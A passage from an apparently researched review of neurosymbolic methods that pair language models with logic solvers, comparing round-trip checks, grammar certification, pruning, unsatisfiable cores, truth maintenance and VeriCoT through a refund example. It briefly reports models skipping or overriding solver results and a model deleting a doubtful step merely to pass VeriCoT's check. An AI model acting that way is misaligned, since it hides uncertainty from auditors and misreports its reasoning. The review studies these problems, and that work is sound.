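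A higher pass rate does not necessarily mean better formulas, because the equivalence check compares the second formula with the first, not with the original sentence. Suppose the first translation drops the condition from the shop's rule and produces ∀x Refund(x). If this is accurately translated back into English as "Every item qualifies for a refund" and then into logic again as ∀x Refund(x), the rule passes. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the check misses an omission that appears in both formulas, but it also misses any other error in the first formula if the next two translations are accurate. Repairs can also raise the pass rate without improving the first formula, which is the one the system will use. Claude traced 55% of the faults in its traffic translations and 60% of those in its wildlife translations to the final step, where a repair does not change the first formula.

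The check is somewhat informative, probably because a rule that is hard to translate once is hard to translate again. Amrollahi and colleagues used a separate small model to compare each original rule with its back-translation. After repair, the model classified the two as unrelated or contradictory 1.4 to 2.5 times as often for rules that failed the check as for rules that passed. It still flagged about 16% of the passing rules. One of the researchers also read 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing the verdicts, and found small errors in 1 of the 14 that had passed and 3 of the 11 that had failed. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that many failures are false alarms.

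Some rules failed with every repair method, typically because they contained exceptions, nested conditions, or numerical limits that depend on something else. All three are common in returns policies.

### Comparing the formula with a grammar

In *FOL-Proof*, Clark and Katz (2026) tested several kinds of check by planting single errors in correct formulas. On ProofWriter, a benchmark of simple rules and facts, their version of the round trip accepted 90.3% of the correct formulas but rejected only 22.0% of the altered ones. On PrOntoQA, a similar benchmark, the figures were 94.2% and 16.0%. They used small models, with up to about 7 billion parameters. A stronger model would translate more accurately, but that would also make it more likely to preserve an error in the first formula throughout the round trip.

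Their own method, FOL-Proof, derives the meaning of the English sentence without a language model. A large hand-written grammar of English lists the possible analyses of the sentence, and fixed rules convert each one into a formula. A solver then checks whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of them. If the solver finds a match, FOL-Proof certifies the formula. If FOL-Proof has searched every analysis it can handle without finding a match, it rejects the formula. Otherwise it abstains.

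The grammar can return more than one reading because sentences are often ambiguous. "Every student read a book" could mean that each student read some book or other:

∀y (Student(y) → ∃x (Book(x) ∧ Read(y, x)))

It could also mean that there is one book which they all read:

∃x (Book(x) ∧ ∀y (Student(y) → Read(y, x)))

FOL-Proof accepts both. A check against a single reference formula would reject one of them.

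FOL-Proof made no mistakes on the planted errors. On translations written by three small language models, it agreed with the reference labels in 99.7% to 100% of cases across four benchmarks. The best alternative on each benchmark averaged between 63.9% and 86.0% across correct and incorrect formulas. Most alternatives either accepted or rejected nearly everything.

The few disagreements involved sentences of the form "Some A is not P". FOL-Proof certified formulas that mean "No A is P", because the grammar allows "not" to apply to the whole sentence. Clark and Katz point out that accuracy rises to 100% if these sentences are counted as ambiguous, though they accept that speakers would not ordinarily mean this. For example, a shop policy that reads "Some sale items are not refundable" could be certified as meaning that no sale items are refundable.

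The larger drawback is that certification leaves many questions unanswered. Clark and Katz tried a policy of answering a question only if FOL-Proof had certified the question and every premise. All the answers given were right, but the system answered only 25.5% of ProofWriter questions, 56.7% of PrOntoQA questions and 70.2% of questions from a third benchmark, RuleTaker. Without certification, taking the first translation that ran got 76.5% of the ProofWriter questions right, but 14.8% of the answers given were wrong.

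Translation would probably work less well on real policies than on these benchmarks, whose sentences come from a narrow, controlled form of English. FOL-Proof does not support unrestricted relative clauses, words such as "may" and "must", or pronouns that refer to something in an earlier sentence. Its logic has no functions, so it cannot express the subtraction in *r* − *d* ≤ 30. Clark and Katz used a language model to help write a set of conversion rules for each benchmark's conventions, and a new domain would need its own set.

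They also tested whether the verdicts help a model correct itself. Of 500 rejected translations, 4.8% were certified within three attempts when the model simply tried again, 22.8% when it received a short diagnosis, and 62.6% when it was shown the grammar's own formulas. In the last case, however, much of the translation came from the grammar.

### Sampling several translations

Ni and colleagues' Draft-and-Prune method needs no grammar. For each question, a language model writes up to 20 plans in plain English. Each plan lists the entities in the puzzle, their possible values, and how to turn each sentence into a constraint. The model then writes one program per plan. It uses random sampling only for the plans, which varies the interpretations without adding many syntax errors.

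A solver runs each program against every answer option. The system discards a program if no option satisfies it, which suggests that its constraints contradict each other, or if several do, which suggests that a constraint is missing. It then chooses an answer by a vote among the remaining programs.

With GPT-4 on AR-LSAT, a single program was right 41.78% of the time, and a vote among 20 programs raised accuracy only to 45.13%. Discarding the ill-defined programs before the vote raised it to 78.43%. On three easier benchmarks, discarding them made almost no difference because accuracy was already above 98%. Newer models start from higher accuracy. With ten plans per question, DeepSeek-R1 reached 93.83% and Kimi-K2.5 reached 95.43%, although Kimi-K2.5 did no better than when it reasoned without a solver.

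The pruning test works because an exam question has exactly one right option. It could give wrong results where the facts do not determine the answer. In the refund case, the delivery date is missing, so a faithful translation leaves both a refund and a refusal possible. If those were the only options, Draft-and-Prune would discard every faithful program and keep the ones that contain an unflagged assumption about the date. A designer would have to add "cannot tell" as an option.

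A program can also have exactly one answer and still be wrong. GPT-4 failed on 51 of the 230 exam questions in the run that Ni and colleagues analysed. No program survived for 19 of these, every surviving program was wrong for another 16, and a correct program survived but was outvoted for the last 16. Sampling also uses many tokens, about 125,000 per question for 20 plans with GPT-4o.

Voting hides disagreement between translations, which an auditor might prefer to see. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 formalize each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine five times, and used a solver to compare the results. Twelve requirements produced formulas that were not equivalent. One of these requirements set a permitted temperature range of 33°C to 40°C, and the formulas differed on whether the limits were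 allowed. The solver returned the exact temperatures at which the formulas differed, and the model used these to rewrite the requirement more precisely.

After rewriting, all 12 requirements produced consistent formulas. That shows the new wording is clear, but it may not match what the engineers meant, so Hall and Eiers have a person review the rewritten requirement. The shop's policy could benefit from the same process, since "within 30 days of receipt" leaves unclear whether the day of receipt counts as the first day. Agreement among the samples is weaker evidence, because five translations by one model can share the same misreading.

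### Checking premises before they enter

In *CPUNeSy* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes facts and if-then rules for a solver. Each proposal must pass two checks before it becomes a premise: the source must support it, and its predicate must belong to a permitted vocabulary, which excludes every predicate that appears as the conclusion of a rule. In the refund case, the model could propose a receipt date as a fact, but not "the shop owes a refund", which the solver would have to derive from a rule.

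The vocabulary check blocks GPT-5's most common addition by construction if the conclusion uses a predicate reserved for rules. But in the original experiments, the restriction was only an instruction in the prompt, much like the axiom lock in Kim and colleagues' study. Li and colleagues later tested an enforced version by inserting forbidden conclusions into recorded proposals and replaying them.

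It is harder to check whether the source supports a permitted fact, and for text a language model does this check. Li and colleagues measured the check's effect using ContractNLI, a set of questions about contracts. The system translated each contract twice and answered only if both versions led to the same result. They then added the source check, keeping the translations fixed. With DeepSeek, the check withheld 63 of the 252 wrong answers that had passed the agreement test, along with 51 correct answers. With Seed, another model, it withheld 8 of 128 wrong answers and 14 correct ones. The check looks worthwhile for DeepSeek if a wrong answer is much worse than no answer, but it looks like a poor trade for Seed. With all the checks in place, DeepSeek answered 79.9% of the questions, and 88.7% of its answers were right. Seed answered 93.0%, and 87.6% of its answers were right.

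On 240 legal questions that each needed two to four reasoning steps, a solver using a single unchecked translation got 98.8% right. The gated system answered 233 questions, all correctly, and refused the other seven, for a score of 97.1% when refusals count as errors. The unchecked solver missed only about three questions, so there were few errors for the gate to prevent.

Li and colleagues found that the gate did worst with models that made the same mistake in both translations. On the legal questions, DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-72B each scored 7.9 points lower with the gated system than with the better of two methods that used no solver. Repeating a translation cannot reveal a misreading that the model makes every time, and a source checker with the same bias will approve it. A checker from a different model family, such as Claude diagnosing GPT-5.2's translations, might share fewer of these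 errors. It could still accept a faulty translation, as the judge from another family did with DeepSeek-R1's version of the Tokyo premise.

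## Running the logic and recording the derivation

Once the facts and rules are written as formulas, a solver can test whether a conclusion follows from them, usually through proof by contradiction. It adds the negation of the conclusion to these premises and looks for a situation in which all the statements are true. If none exists, the statements are *unsatisfiable*, and the premises entail the conclusion.

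In the refund case, let day 0 be 27 February 2026, so that 31 March is day 32. The solver receives three premises (↔ means "if and only if"):

- Refund ↔ *r* − *d* ≤ 30, from the returns policy
- *r* = 32, the date of return
- *d* = 0, the assumption A1

To test the refusal, ¬Refund, the system adds its negation, Refund. The policy then requires *r* − *d* ≤ 30, but the two dates give *r* − *d* = 32. The four statements cannot all be true, so the refusal follows.

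### Follows, contradicted or undetermined

If this check produces no contradiction, the premises either rule out the conclusion or leave it open. A second check, with the conclusion itself added to the premises, shows which.

| Premises plus the conclusion | Premises plus its negation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | The conclusion follows |
| Unsatisfiable | Satisfiable | The premises contradict the conclusion |
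| Satisfiable | Satisfiable | Undetermined |
| Unsatisfiable | Unsatisfiable | The premises contradict each other |

Without A1, the refund is undetermined. The solver can return an example for each satisfiable check, such as receipt on day 0 for no refund and receipt on day 3 for a refund. The examples differ in the delivery date, so the reviewer knows to ask the carrier for that date.

A "satisfiable" result means that a statement is consistent with the policy, which is weaker than a proof but easy to mistake for one. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, a documentation page for a commercial policy checker, gives the example of a parental leave policy that requires a year of service and a form. A chatbot tells an employee that they qualify because they have worked there for two years. The checker returns "satisfiable" because the reply does not contradict the policy,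 but the employee may not have submitted the form.

Language models make the same mistake when they use solvers. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs for Z3, a widely used solver that handles arithmetic as well as logic. They point out that a model that only adds the conclusion and gets "satisfiable" may have verified only consistency. Training raised the share of "unsatisfiable" results from 12.3% to 35.3% of solver calls for their smallest model, which suggests more use of proof by contradiction. The ideal share is unclear, because some puzzles ask for an arrangement that satisfies the constraints.

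A solver can also run out of time or return "unknown". Ganguly and colleagues stop Z3 after 30 seconds and classify timeouts, along with syntax errors, as unresolved. A trace should record these outcomes separately from undetermined results. "Undetermined" means the solver has shown that the premises are insufficient, so somebody needs to find another fact. After a timeout, the premises may be sufficient, and the sensible response is to allow more time or simplify the formulas.

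### Contradictory premises

Contradictory premises entail everything, so a system has to check its premises for contradictions before it tests a conclusion. Suppose it retrieves the current policy, with a 30-day window, and an old web page with a 14-day window. The goods arrived on 11 March, 20 days before the return, so the refund is due under the first rule but not under the second. If the system tests only whether a refund follows, it adds ¬Refund, finds a contradiction and reports a proof, even though the same premises also prove ¬Refund.

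Ganguly and colleagues first check that the premises are satisfiable. AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckImpossibleFinding* is a separate result for contradictory premises or rules, and it lists the rules involved.

This check can miss a conflict that doesn't affect the case. After 32 days, both rules refuse the refund, so the premises are consistent. If the delivery date is missing, the premises are also consistent, but the solver can then infer from an outdated web page that the goods did not arrive between 1 and 16 March, because the two rules would disagree for any of those dates. To find such conflicts in advance, the shop could have the solver search for any pair of dates for which the two rules give different answers.

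### What the record can contain

The trace can store the derivation as a graph, with an arrow to each statement from the statements that produced it. For the refund, the graph has six entries:

| Step | Statement | Derived from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund ↔ *r* − *d* ≤ 30 | Returns policy |
| 2 | *r* = 32 | Order record |
| 3 | *d* = 0 | A1 (no source) |
| 4 | *r* − *d* = 32 | 2, 3 |
| 5 | ¬(*r* − *d* ≤ 30) | 4 |
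| 6 | ¬Refund | 1, 5 |

A reviewer can work back from the refusal to A1, or forward from A1 to see that steps 4, 5 and 6 depend on it. General-purpose solvers can produce a similar record. Z3, for example, can return proofs (Bjørner 2025, *Programming Z3*), and each step names an inference rule and its premises. These proofs can be long and hard to read, so a reviewer may prefer a shorter record.

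One such record is an *unsatisfiable core*, a subset of the statements that is contradictory on its own. For the refusal, the core consists of the policy, the return date, A1 and the negated conclusion. If the file also held the price and the customer's address, the core would include neither. It also omits the order date, because A1 gives the receipt date directly as day 0. If the system had written A1 as "the receipt date equals the order date", the core would also have included the order date. The wording of an assumption can therefore determine which sources appear to matter.

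A core may include statements that are not needed for the contradiction. One remedy is deletion, which *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses when a solver does not supply a core. Software removes a statement and runs the solver again. If the contradiction disappears, it restores the statement; otherwise the statement stays out. After one pass through all the statements, the core is *minimal*, meaning that removing any remaining statement would end the contradiction.

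Bjørner explains that Z3's cores contain only statements the programmer has marked for tracking. If the software adds A1 without marking it, A1 can decide the case without appearing in the core. The documentation of Alloy, a tool for analysing software designs, also suggests using cores to find claims that hold only vacuously. If the core for the refusal did not contain the negated conclusion, the premises would contradict each other and the proof would not support the refusal.

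*From Errors to Proofs* (2026) uses minimal cores to repair translations. When a translated puzzle has no solution, the system sends the core to the language model and prompts it to revise the translation using the original text. This makes sense when the original puzzle has a solution, because a contradiction then points to a translation error. It would be risky for the shop's two refund windows, because both translations are accurate. The model could remove the contradiction only by dropping or misreporting one of the pages, so a person should decide which page applies.

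### Several valid derivations

A conclusion can follow from the same premises in more than one way. Suppose the shop also requires goods to be unused for a refund, and its inspection found that this customer had used them. The refusal then has two independent grounds, the 32 days and the use. Each ground gives its own minimal core, and a solver may return only one of the two cores.

If the trace contains the core with A1, a reviewer might learn from the carrier that the goods arrived on 2 March and expect the refund to go through, but the shop would still refuse it. The trace is faithful because the solver did derive the refusal from A1, but it records one sufficient reason, which the reviewer has mistaken for the only one.

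Software can list every minimal core, although the number of cores can grow exponentially with the number of premises. It can test a single assumption, such as A1, with less computation by removing it and running both checks again. If the refusal still follows, A1 was not necessary.

### Moxia

A trace is faithful by construction if the recorded steps are the ones that produced the answer. Bruno (2026), in *Moxia*, claims this for a system that answers maths problems using ordinary algebra software. Moxia has 5,741 routes, each for one form of problem, and selects a route by matching patterns in the text. On about a quarter of the routes, a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, rewrites the problem in a fixed format. A program then computes the answer or returns none.

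In one problem, the task is to count the ways seven people can sit at a round table if no two of Pierre, Rosa and Thomas are neighbours. The language model supplies only the numbers, "n=7 k=3". The program counts 3! = 6 ways to seat the other four people, which leaves four gaps between them, and 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways to put the three in different gaps. The total is 6 × 24 = 144. The program logs each step with its mathematical justification, and separate software turns the log into sentences. That software uses no language model and has no access to the problem, so it cannot add a step that is missing from the log.

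On the 5,000 test problems of MATH, a benchmark of competition-style mathematics, Moxia answered 4,780 correctly and declined the other 220. Bruno designed the routes using these same test problems, so the score mostly measures how many of the benchmark's problem forms have a route. Bruno has withdrawn an earlier claim that a 500-problem subset was held out.

Moxia did worse on problems it was not designed for. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it answered 1,100 of 1,319 questions and got 84.5% of those right. On GSM-Hard, a version with larger numbers, it answered 921 of 1,319 and got 68.4% of those right. When the language model turns a word problem into the wrong equations, Moxia solves it "faithfully and wrongly", as Bruno puts it.

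These figures measure correctness, while the case for faithfulness rests mainly on the design. The results suggest that calling the explanations faithful "by construction" is a little too strong. For seven of the correct answers, the route computed an answer but its explanation code did not handle the problem, so answers and explanations probably come from partly separate code. Moxia also exports some answers as theorems for Lean to check. Bruno's first check found that two correct answers had been exported as false theorems, one of them missing a coefficient. Bruno repaired them, and all 3,142 theorems in the released results now pass. Even a deterministic program can therefore produce a record that doesn't match its computation, if different code produces each.

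Bruno has published the answers, explanations and theorems but not the program, so outsiders can check whether the steps are valid but not whether the program performed them.

### Where the symbols come from

A perfect record of the computation does not show how a neural network produced the symbols used in it. The driving system that mistook pedestrians for red lights had this problem. Marra and colleagues also describe a network that reads three images of digits and learns only from the rule that the first two digits must add up to the third. It can satisfy the rule by reading every image as 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. Every derivation would then be valid even though the network had misread nearly every digit.

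Moxia's trace includes the language model's transcription, which a reviewer can compare with the original problem. This comparison can show that the model misread the problem, but not why.

*Logic-LM* (2023), an early system that paired a language model with solvers, claims faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct". If the model mistranslates a rule, the answer may be wrong, but the derivation is still faithful because the trace accurately records what the solver did.

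### When a language model makes the inferences

Other designs have a language model draw each conclusion but restrict its input. *Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) splits each reasoning step into two model calls. The first call selects statements from the text, for example that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf. The second call receives only those statements, without the question, and infers that Emily is afraid of mice. The software adds this conclusion to the text and repeats the process for a fixed number of steps. The last inference is the answer.

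When the model could write its selection freely, it often made up facts. Creswell and colleagues therefore had it score the existing statements, and the software chose the most probable one. They call the trace causal because each inference depends on the selection before it. With this method, a 7-billion-parameter model more than doubled its performance on ten sets of logic problems.

The trace reliably shows which statements the model received at each step. But no program checks that the inference follows from them, and the model could add information from its training. The call that selects statements also includes the question, so the model could choose statements that lead to an answer it already favours. A successor, *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022), still uses the model's final inference to answer the question.

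In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023), a language model breaks the question into smaller ones and writes code with comments. An interpreter or another deterministic solver then runs the code to get the answer. The method also improved accuracy on most tasks. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 50.8 percentage points when the model had to predict the result of its own code instead of having the solver run it.

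The comments contain a kind of derivation graph, in which each smaller question lists the earlier ones it depends on. The interpreter ignores comments, so this graph is a rationale that could disagree with the code. Lyu and colleagues describe the whole chain as faithful, but their guarantee covers only the code.

The code may also do very little of the reasoning. To decide whether a pear would sink in water, the model supplies both densities from memory and the program only compares them. In another case, the model correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but one of its steps was the false claim that Pakistan includes Afghanistan and India. Lyu and colleagues accept that the translation from question to code is "still opaque".

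Adding a solver does not ensure that the final answer follows the solver's result. The models that Ganguly and colleagues trained call Z3 but write the final answer themselves, so the trace can contain a valid proof and an answer that doesn't match it. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, warn that models with access to a solver sometimes skip it or override its result. They want the surrounding software to run a symbolic check on every answer and to call a solver if the answer keeps failing the check.

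Having a checker approve a neural network's answers would prevent answers that break the formal rules, but the record would show only why an answer is acceptable, not why the network produced it. This hardly matters for a sudoku, which has only one solution. But a staff rota may have thousands of valid solutions, and the record would not explain why one nurse got all the night shifts.

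## Finding and recording assumptions

A solver works only from the premises it receives, but people who write policies, contracts and arguments leave out what they expect readers to fill in. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, give the example of someone arguing that you should take an umbrella because the weather report predicts rain. Let *r* stand for the forecast and *u* for taking the umbrella. A solver cannot derive *u* from *r* alone, because *r* and ¬*u* can both be true, but it can if it also receives *r* → *u*, "if the report predicts rain, take an umbrella".

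A failed entailment check therefore shows that something is missing, but many different premises could fill the gap. One of them, "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion", completes any argument, however bad. In the refund case, A1 (the goods arrived on the day of the order) completes the derivation of the refusal, but it is a stronger assumption than necessary. With a return on day 32 and a 30-day window, *d* ≤ 1 is enough, that is, the goods arrived by 28 February. Recording this weaker premise would save the reviewer from having to establish the exact delivery date.

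### Premises from a language model

Language models have learned a lot of common sense, so several systems use them to supply assumptions that a text leaves unstated. Feng and Hunter had DeepSeek v3.2 write one to three statements leading from a premise to a claim, then translated the premise, statements and claim into logic and ran a solver. Since people rarely repeat the same wording exactly, the software treats two phrases as the same if their wording is similar enough, such as "tiger walk" and "tiger move".

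With no added premise, the software found that the claim followed in 49.6% of 250 pairs of events from short stories and 27.6% of 250 short arguments. Adding three generated statements raised these shares to 71.6% and 56.0%, while premises from the original datasets raised them only to 52.0% and 29.2%. The generated premises may not be better, because the model was given the claim before writing them and they may simply share more of its wording. The starting figure of 49.6% is also suspicious. One story begins with Jane teaching piano and ends with her spending the morning over coffee and a book, and the beginning clearly does not entail the end. A check that finds entailment in half of such pairs with no added premise is too loose for an audit.

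*A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter solver. Its system, ARGOS, takes one or two statements that the premises already entail and prompts a language model to complete a rule that begins with them. One example is a school exercise on whether the arctic fox turns white in winter because white absorbs the sun. The text does not cover whether white fur absorbs or reflects sunlight, so the solver returns "unknown". ARGOS could then add the rule that if the fox turns white, it reflects the sun. The same model scores each rule for common sense and relevance, and ARGOS adds the rule to the premises if both scores exceed 0.3. The solver then runs again.

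On a version of the FOLIO benchmark with some facts removed, ARGOS with Llama 3 8B answered 81% of the questions correctly. A solver with no added premises got 43%, and a majority vote among 20 answers from the model got 71%. Some of the added premises led to wrong answers. On a set of puzzles about family relations, ARGOS with a larger Llama model corrected 112 of the model's voted answers but turned 35 correct ones wrong.

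ARGOS has to answer true or false. When the solver cannot decide, ARGOS may use a vote among the model's own answers, and the trace then contains no derivation of the answer. Cotnareanu and colleagues argue that the choice of added facts does not affect the answer as long as those facts are common sense and consistent with the premises. This may be reasonable for facts about arctic foxes, but it does not hold for a missing delivery date, because day 0 and day 3 are both consistent with the shop's file and lead to opposite decisions.

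### Assumption-based truth maintenance

When several assumptions could fill a gap, a system can keep them all and record which results depend on each. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) introduced the classic method, which divides the work between two programs. A problem solver makes inferences and reports each one to an *assumption-based truth maintenance system* (ATMS), which stores them and works out which assumptions each conclusion ultimately rests on.

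A set of assumptions is an *environment*. The ATMS gives every statement a *label*, which lists the environments from which the statement follows. An environment that leads to a contradiction is a *nogood*, and the ATMS removes it and any environment that contains it from every label. It also keeps labels minimal, so if a statement follows from assumption A1 alone, its label does not also list A1 together with A2.

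For the refund, suppose the system has four assumptions:

- A1: the goods arrived on day 0, the day of the order.
- A2: the goods arrived on day 3, which is 2 March.
- A3: the returns policy with the 30-day window applies.
- A4: the old web page with the 14-day window applies.

The goods have only one arrival date and the shop applies only one window, so A1 contradicts A2 and A3 contradicts A4.

| Statement | Label |
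|---|---|
| The customer returned the goods on day 32 | { } (needs no assumption) |
| 32 days passed | {A1} |
| 29 days passed | {A2} |
| No refund | {A1, A3}, {A1, A4}, {A2, A4} |
| Refund | {A2, A3} |
| Contradiction (nogoods) | {A1, A2}, {A3, A4} |

If the goods arrived on the day of the order, the shop refuses the refund whichever page applies, but if they arrived on day 3, the outcome depends on which page applies. Suppose the carrier confirms that the goods arrived on 2 March. That date becomes a fact, A1 becomes a nogood on its own, and the labels shrink to {A3} for a refund and {A4} for a refusal. The reviewer then only needs to find out which page was in force.

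Unlike a single unsatisfiable core, a label lists every minimal set of assumptions that supports the conclusion, based on the inferences the problem solver has reported. The ATMS can test whether the refusal holds under a new combination of assumptions just by checking whether the combination contains one of these sets. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026), a survey of methods for revising beliefs, lists such what-if analysis among the advantages of the ATMS.

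The method also limits the effect of contradictions. A contradiction between A3 and A4 affects only conclusions that depend on both, so the system can keep both pages and continue reasoning about each. De Kleer wanted this for diagnosing electronic circuits, where each assumption is that one component works. If the predicted and measured voltages conflict, at least one of the components involved is faulty.

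De Kleer also separates the decision to assume something from what is assumed. In the refund case, the decision is to use the order date whenever the delivery date is missing, which leads to the assumption that these goods arrived on 27 February. If the order contained a kettle and a lamp, the same decision would support an arrival date for each, and withdrawing it would remove both dates. An auditor needs both entries to tell whether an error is limited to one date or comes from a decision that may affect hundreds of cases.

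The main drawback is size, since *n* assumptions can produce up to 2ⁿ environments. The four assumptions above give 16, nine of which are free of contradictions. Labels avoid listing them all but can also grow long. De Kleer recommends the ATMS for tasks that need all or most of the possible solutions, and acknowledges that making it look for just one takes extra work.

A system with a small rule base can do the same what-if analysis by recomputing everything after each change. ABDA-NL, the tool for exploring legal disputes, does this in milliseconds for its built-in cases. Bowers and colleagues also treat general principles as assumptions. In *Popov v. Hayashi*, Popov testified that he had full control of the baseball, and one rule accepts such testimony unless an exception applies. The exception rests on the principle that inconsistent testimony is unreliable. If a user doubts that principle,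 they can suspend it, and the objection to Popov's testimony disappears.

Both systems can track an assumption only after somebody has declared it. The one-pass reply to the customer ("You returned the goods 32 days after you received them") contains no declared assumptions, so a different tool has to find the unstated ones.

### VeriCoT

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025) present *VeriCoT*, a system that looks for unstated premises in a language model's written reasoning. It takes the steps in order and keeps a growing set of accepted formulas. A language model translates each step into logic, and the solver Z3 checks whether the accepted formulas contradict or entail it. If they do neither, the language model proposes premises from the question, the source document or common sense. VeriCoT discards any premise that contradicts the accepted formulas and tests whether the rest are enough to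 entail the step.

A step can fail in three ways. It is *untranslatable* if the model cannot express it in the supported logic, *contradicted* if it conflicts with the accepted formulas, and *ungrounded* if VeriCoT finds no adequate premises for it. The reasoning passes only if every step does.

The worked example asks whether Charlie qualifies for a benefit in 2023.

| Step in the written reasoning | Premise that VeriCoT adds | Source |
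|---|---|---|
| Charlie's birth year is 2005 and he lives with his parent, Bob | The same statement | Question |
| Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | A person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year | Common sense |
| A child aged 18 or younger who lives with a parent qualifies | A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies | Source document |
| Charlie qualifies in 2023 | None | None needed |

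VeriCoT has no accepted statements at the first step, so it has to find support in the question. At the second, it has the birth year but no rule connecting birth years to ages. Once that rule is added, 2023 − 2005 = 18 gives the person's maximum age. The third step misstates the document's age limit, which is 21, but still passes because anyone aged 18 or younger is also under 21. The conclusion then follows from the earlier steps.

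Feng and colleagues add that VeriCoT would report a contradiction if the second step had said Charlie was at most 15. This is a slip, because the added premise sets only an upper limit on his age, and the formulas would allow him to be 12. The claim would be unsupported, and contradicting it would require another premise, such as that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year minus one.

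The tests of VeriCoT used Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 400 logic puzzles from ProofWriter, 340 biomedical questions from BioASQ and 367 tax-law questions from SARA. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other three.

| Dataset | Passed (%) | Right answers among passed (%) | Right answers overall (%) | Right answers among the rest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 | 94.1 | 75.8 | 60.8 |
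| BioASQ | 25.3 | 84.3 | 81.4 | 80.5 |
| SARA | 15.2 | 87.0 | 80.0 | 78.8 |

A pass is informative on the logic puzzles. On the biomedical and tax sets, it is much less informative than the precision figures suggest, because about 80% of the model's answers were correct anyway. Only about 86 biomedical answers and 56 tax answers passed, so the small advantages on those sets could be due to chance. A failure is almost no help in judging whether a biomedical or tax answer is wrong.

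When the premise search was switched off, the pass rates fell to 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%, which shows how much was missing from the written reasoning.

VeriCoT can prove that the steps follow from the premises it found, but the premises may be false. As an optional check, a language model judges whether the source supports each premise taken from a text and whether each common-sense premise is acceptable. It approved 87.3% to 96.4% of the premises from texts and 83.9% to 93.0% of the common-sense ones, depending on the dataset. It also judged about a fifth of the common-sense premises unnecessary. These are one model's judgments of another model's output, reported without a human check, so they are weak evidence that the premises are sound.

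A bad added premise can also make good reasoning fail. In one biomedical example, the reasoning concludes that certain channels in cell membranes could deliver large drug molecules. VeriCoT reports a contradiction because the channels pass molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass) and, under an added common-sense premise, all such drugs are heavier than that. Feng and colleagues treat this as a subtle flaw in the reasoning. But the source text presents the delivery of large molecules through these channels as evidence, so the conflict may lie in the source or in the added premise.

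VeriCoT can also return its findings to the model and have it revise the reasoning. Without the optional judge, this raised pass rates by 8 to 15 percentage points but changed accuracy by less than two points in either direction, so the revisions mostly just made the reasoning more likely to pass. In one tax case, the original reasoning noted that there "might be jurisdictional implications". The logic could not express "might", so the step failed. The model got a pass by deleting it, which removed a doubt that an auditor would probably have wanted to see.

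More importantly for an audit, VeriCoT searches for premises that would support existing reasoning. The model may have used different premises, or none. In the third step about Charlie, for example, the model wrote a limit of 18, but VeriCoT recorded a premise with a limit of 21. If VeriCoT were given the one-pass refund reply, it might well propose that the goods arrived on the day of the order. That premise would look the same whether the model had assumed this or misread the order date as a delivery date. Reconstructed premises help a reviewer see what they must accept in order to accept the argument, but they don't record how the model reached the answer.

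*Audit-of-Understanding* (Qaraqe and Kurban, 2025) reverses the order and filters out unsupported assumptions before the model answers, so the list of assumptions can shape the answer. In the refund case, though, strict filtering would remove every candidate delivery date, and the system would have to ask somebody or decline to answer.

### Contracts under strict entailment

In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) studied how often sensible readings depend on something unstated. They used ContractNLI, a dataset that pairs passages from real non-disclosure agreements with statements about them. Because the original labels reflect how people interpret contracts, the researchers relabelled the pairs by strict logic. They used a solver to test for entailment and contradiction, and labelled the undetermined pairs neutral.

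They changed 109 labels, including 71 from entailed to neutral and 18 from contradicted to neutral, but only 18 from neutral to another label. In one example, the passage says that the recipient may use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The statement paired with it is that the recipient may not use the information for purposes other than those stated in the agreement. Most readers would accept that the statement follows from the passage, but this requires the assumption that the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure.

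Wang and colleagues report 400 relabelled pairs, but their final labels add up to 500 (153 entailed, 52 contradicted and 295 neutral). They then edited some neutral statements so that the passage entailed or contradicted them, which brought the total to 610. Their figure of 48% for the most common label matches 295 out of 610, so 500 is probably the right number of relabelled pairs. That would mean about 22% of the labels changed.

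They tested five models in several ways. A model could label the pair directly, or it could translate the pair into formulas and then either work out the label from them itself or have Z3 do so. The table gives the percentage of labels that matched the strict labels.

| Model | Direct | Model reasons over formulas | Solver | Invalid programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 74.5 | 0 |
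| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 | 45.3 | 23.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1 | 69.1 | 48.3 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 58.6 | 42.1 | 28.7 |

When the models answered directly, their most common error was usually to call a neutral statement entailed. Claude did this in 20.3% of all cases, despite an instruction not to rely on outside knowledge. The rate rose to 28.9% when Claude still had to answer directly but its prompt also included the instructions for translating into logic and writing down assumptions. The longer prompt may have encouraged it to fill gaps.

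Wang and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off, in which models gain accuracy by using assumptions the text does not support, while the solver is faithful but conservative. The results only partly support this. Invalid programs count as errors and account for 23.6 of DeepSeek's 54.7 percentage points of error with the solver. Better code would recover some of that without any change in logic. Claude's solver result is also uncertain, because the paper's breakdown of its wrong labels adds up to 12.0%. That would mean an accuracy of 88%, well above the reported 74.5% and above Claude's accuracy when it reasons over the formulas itself.

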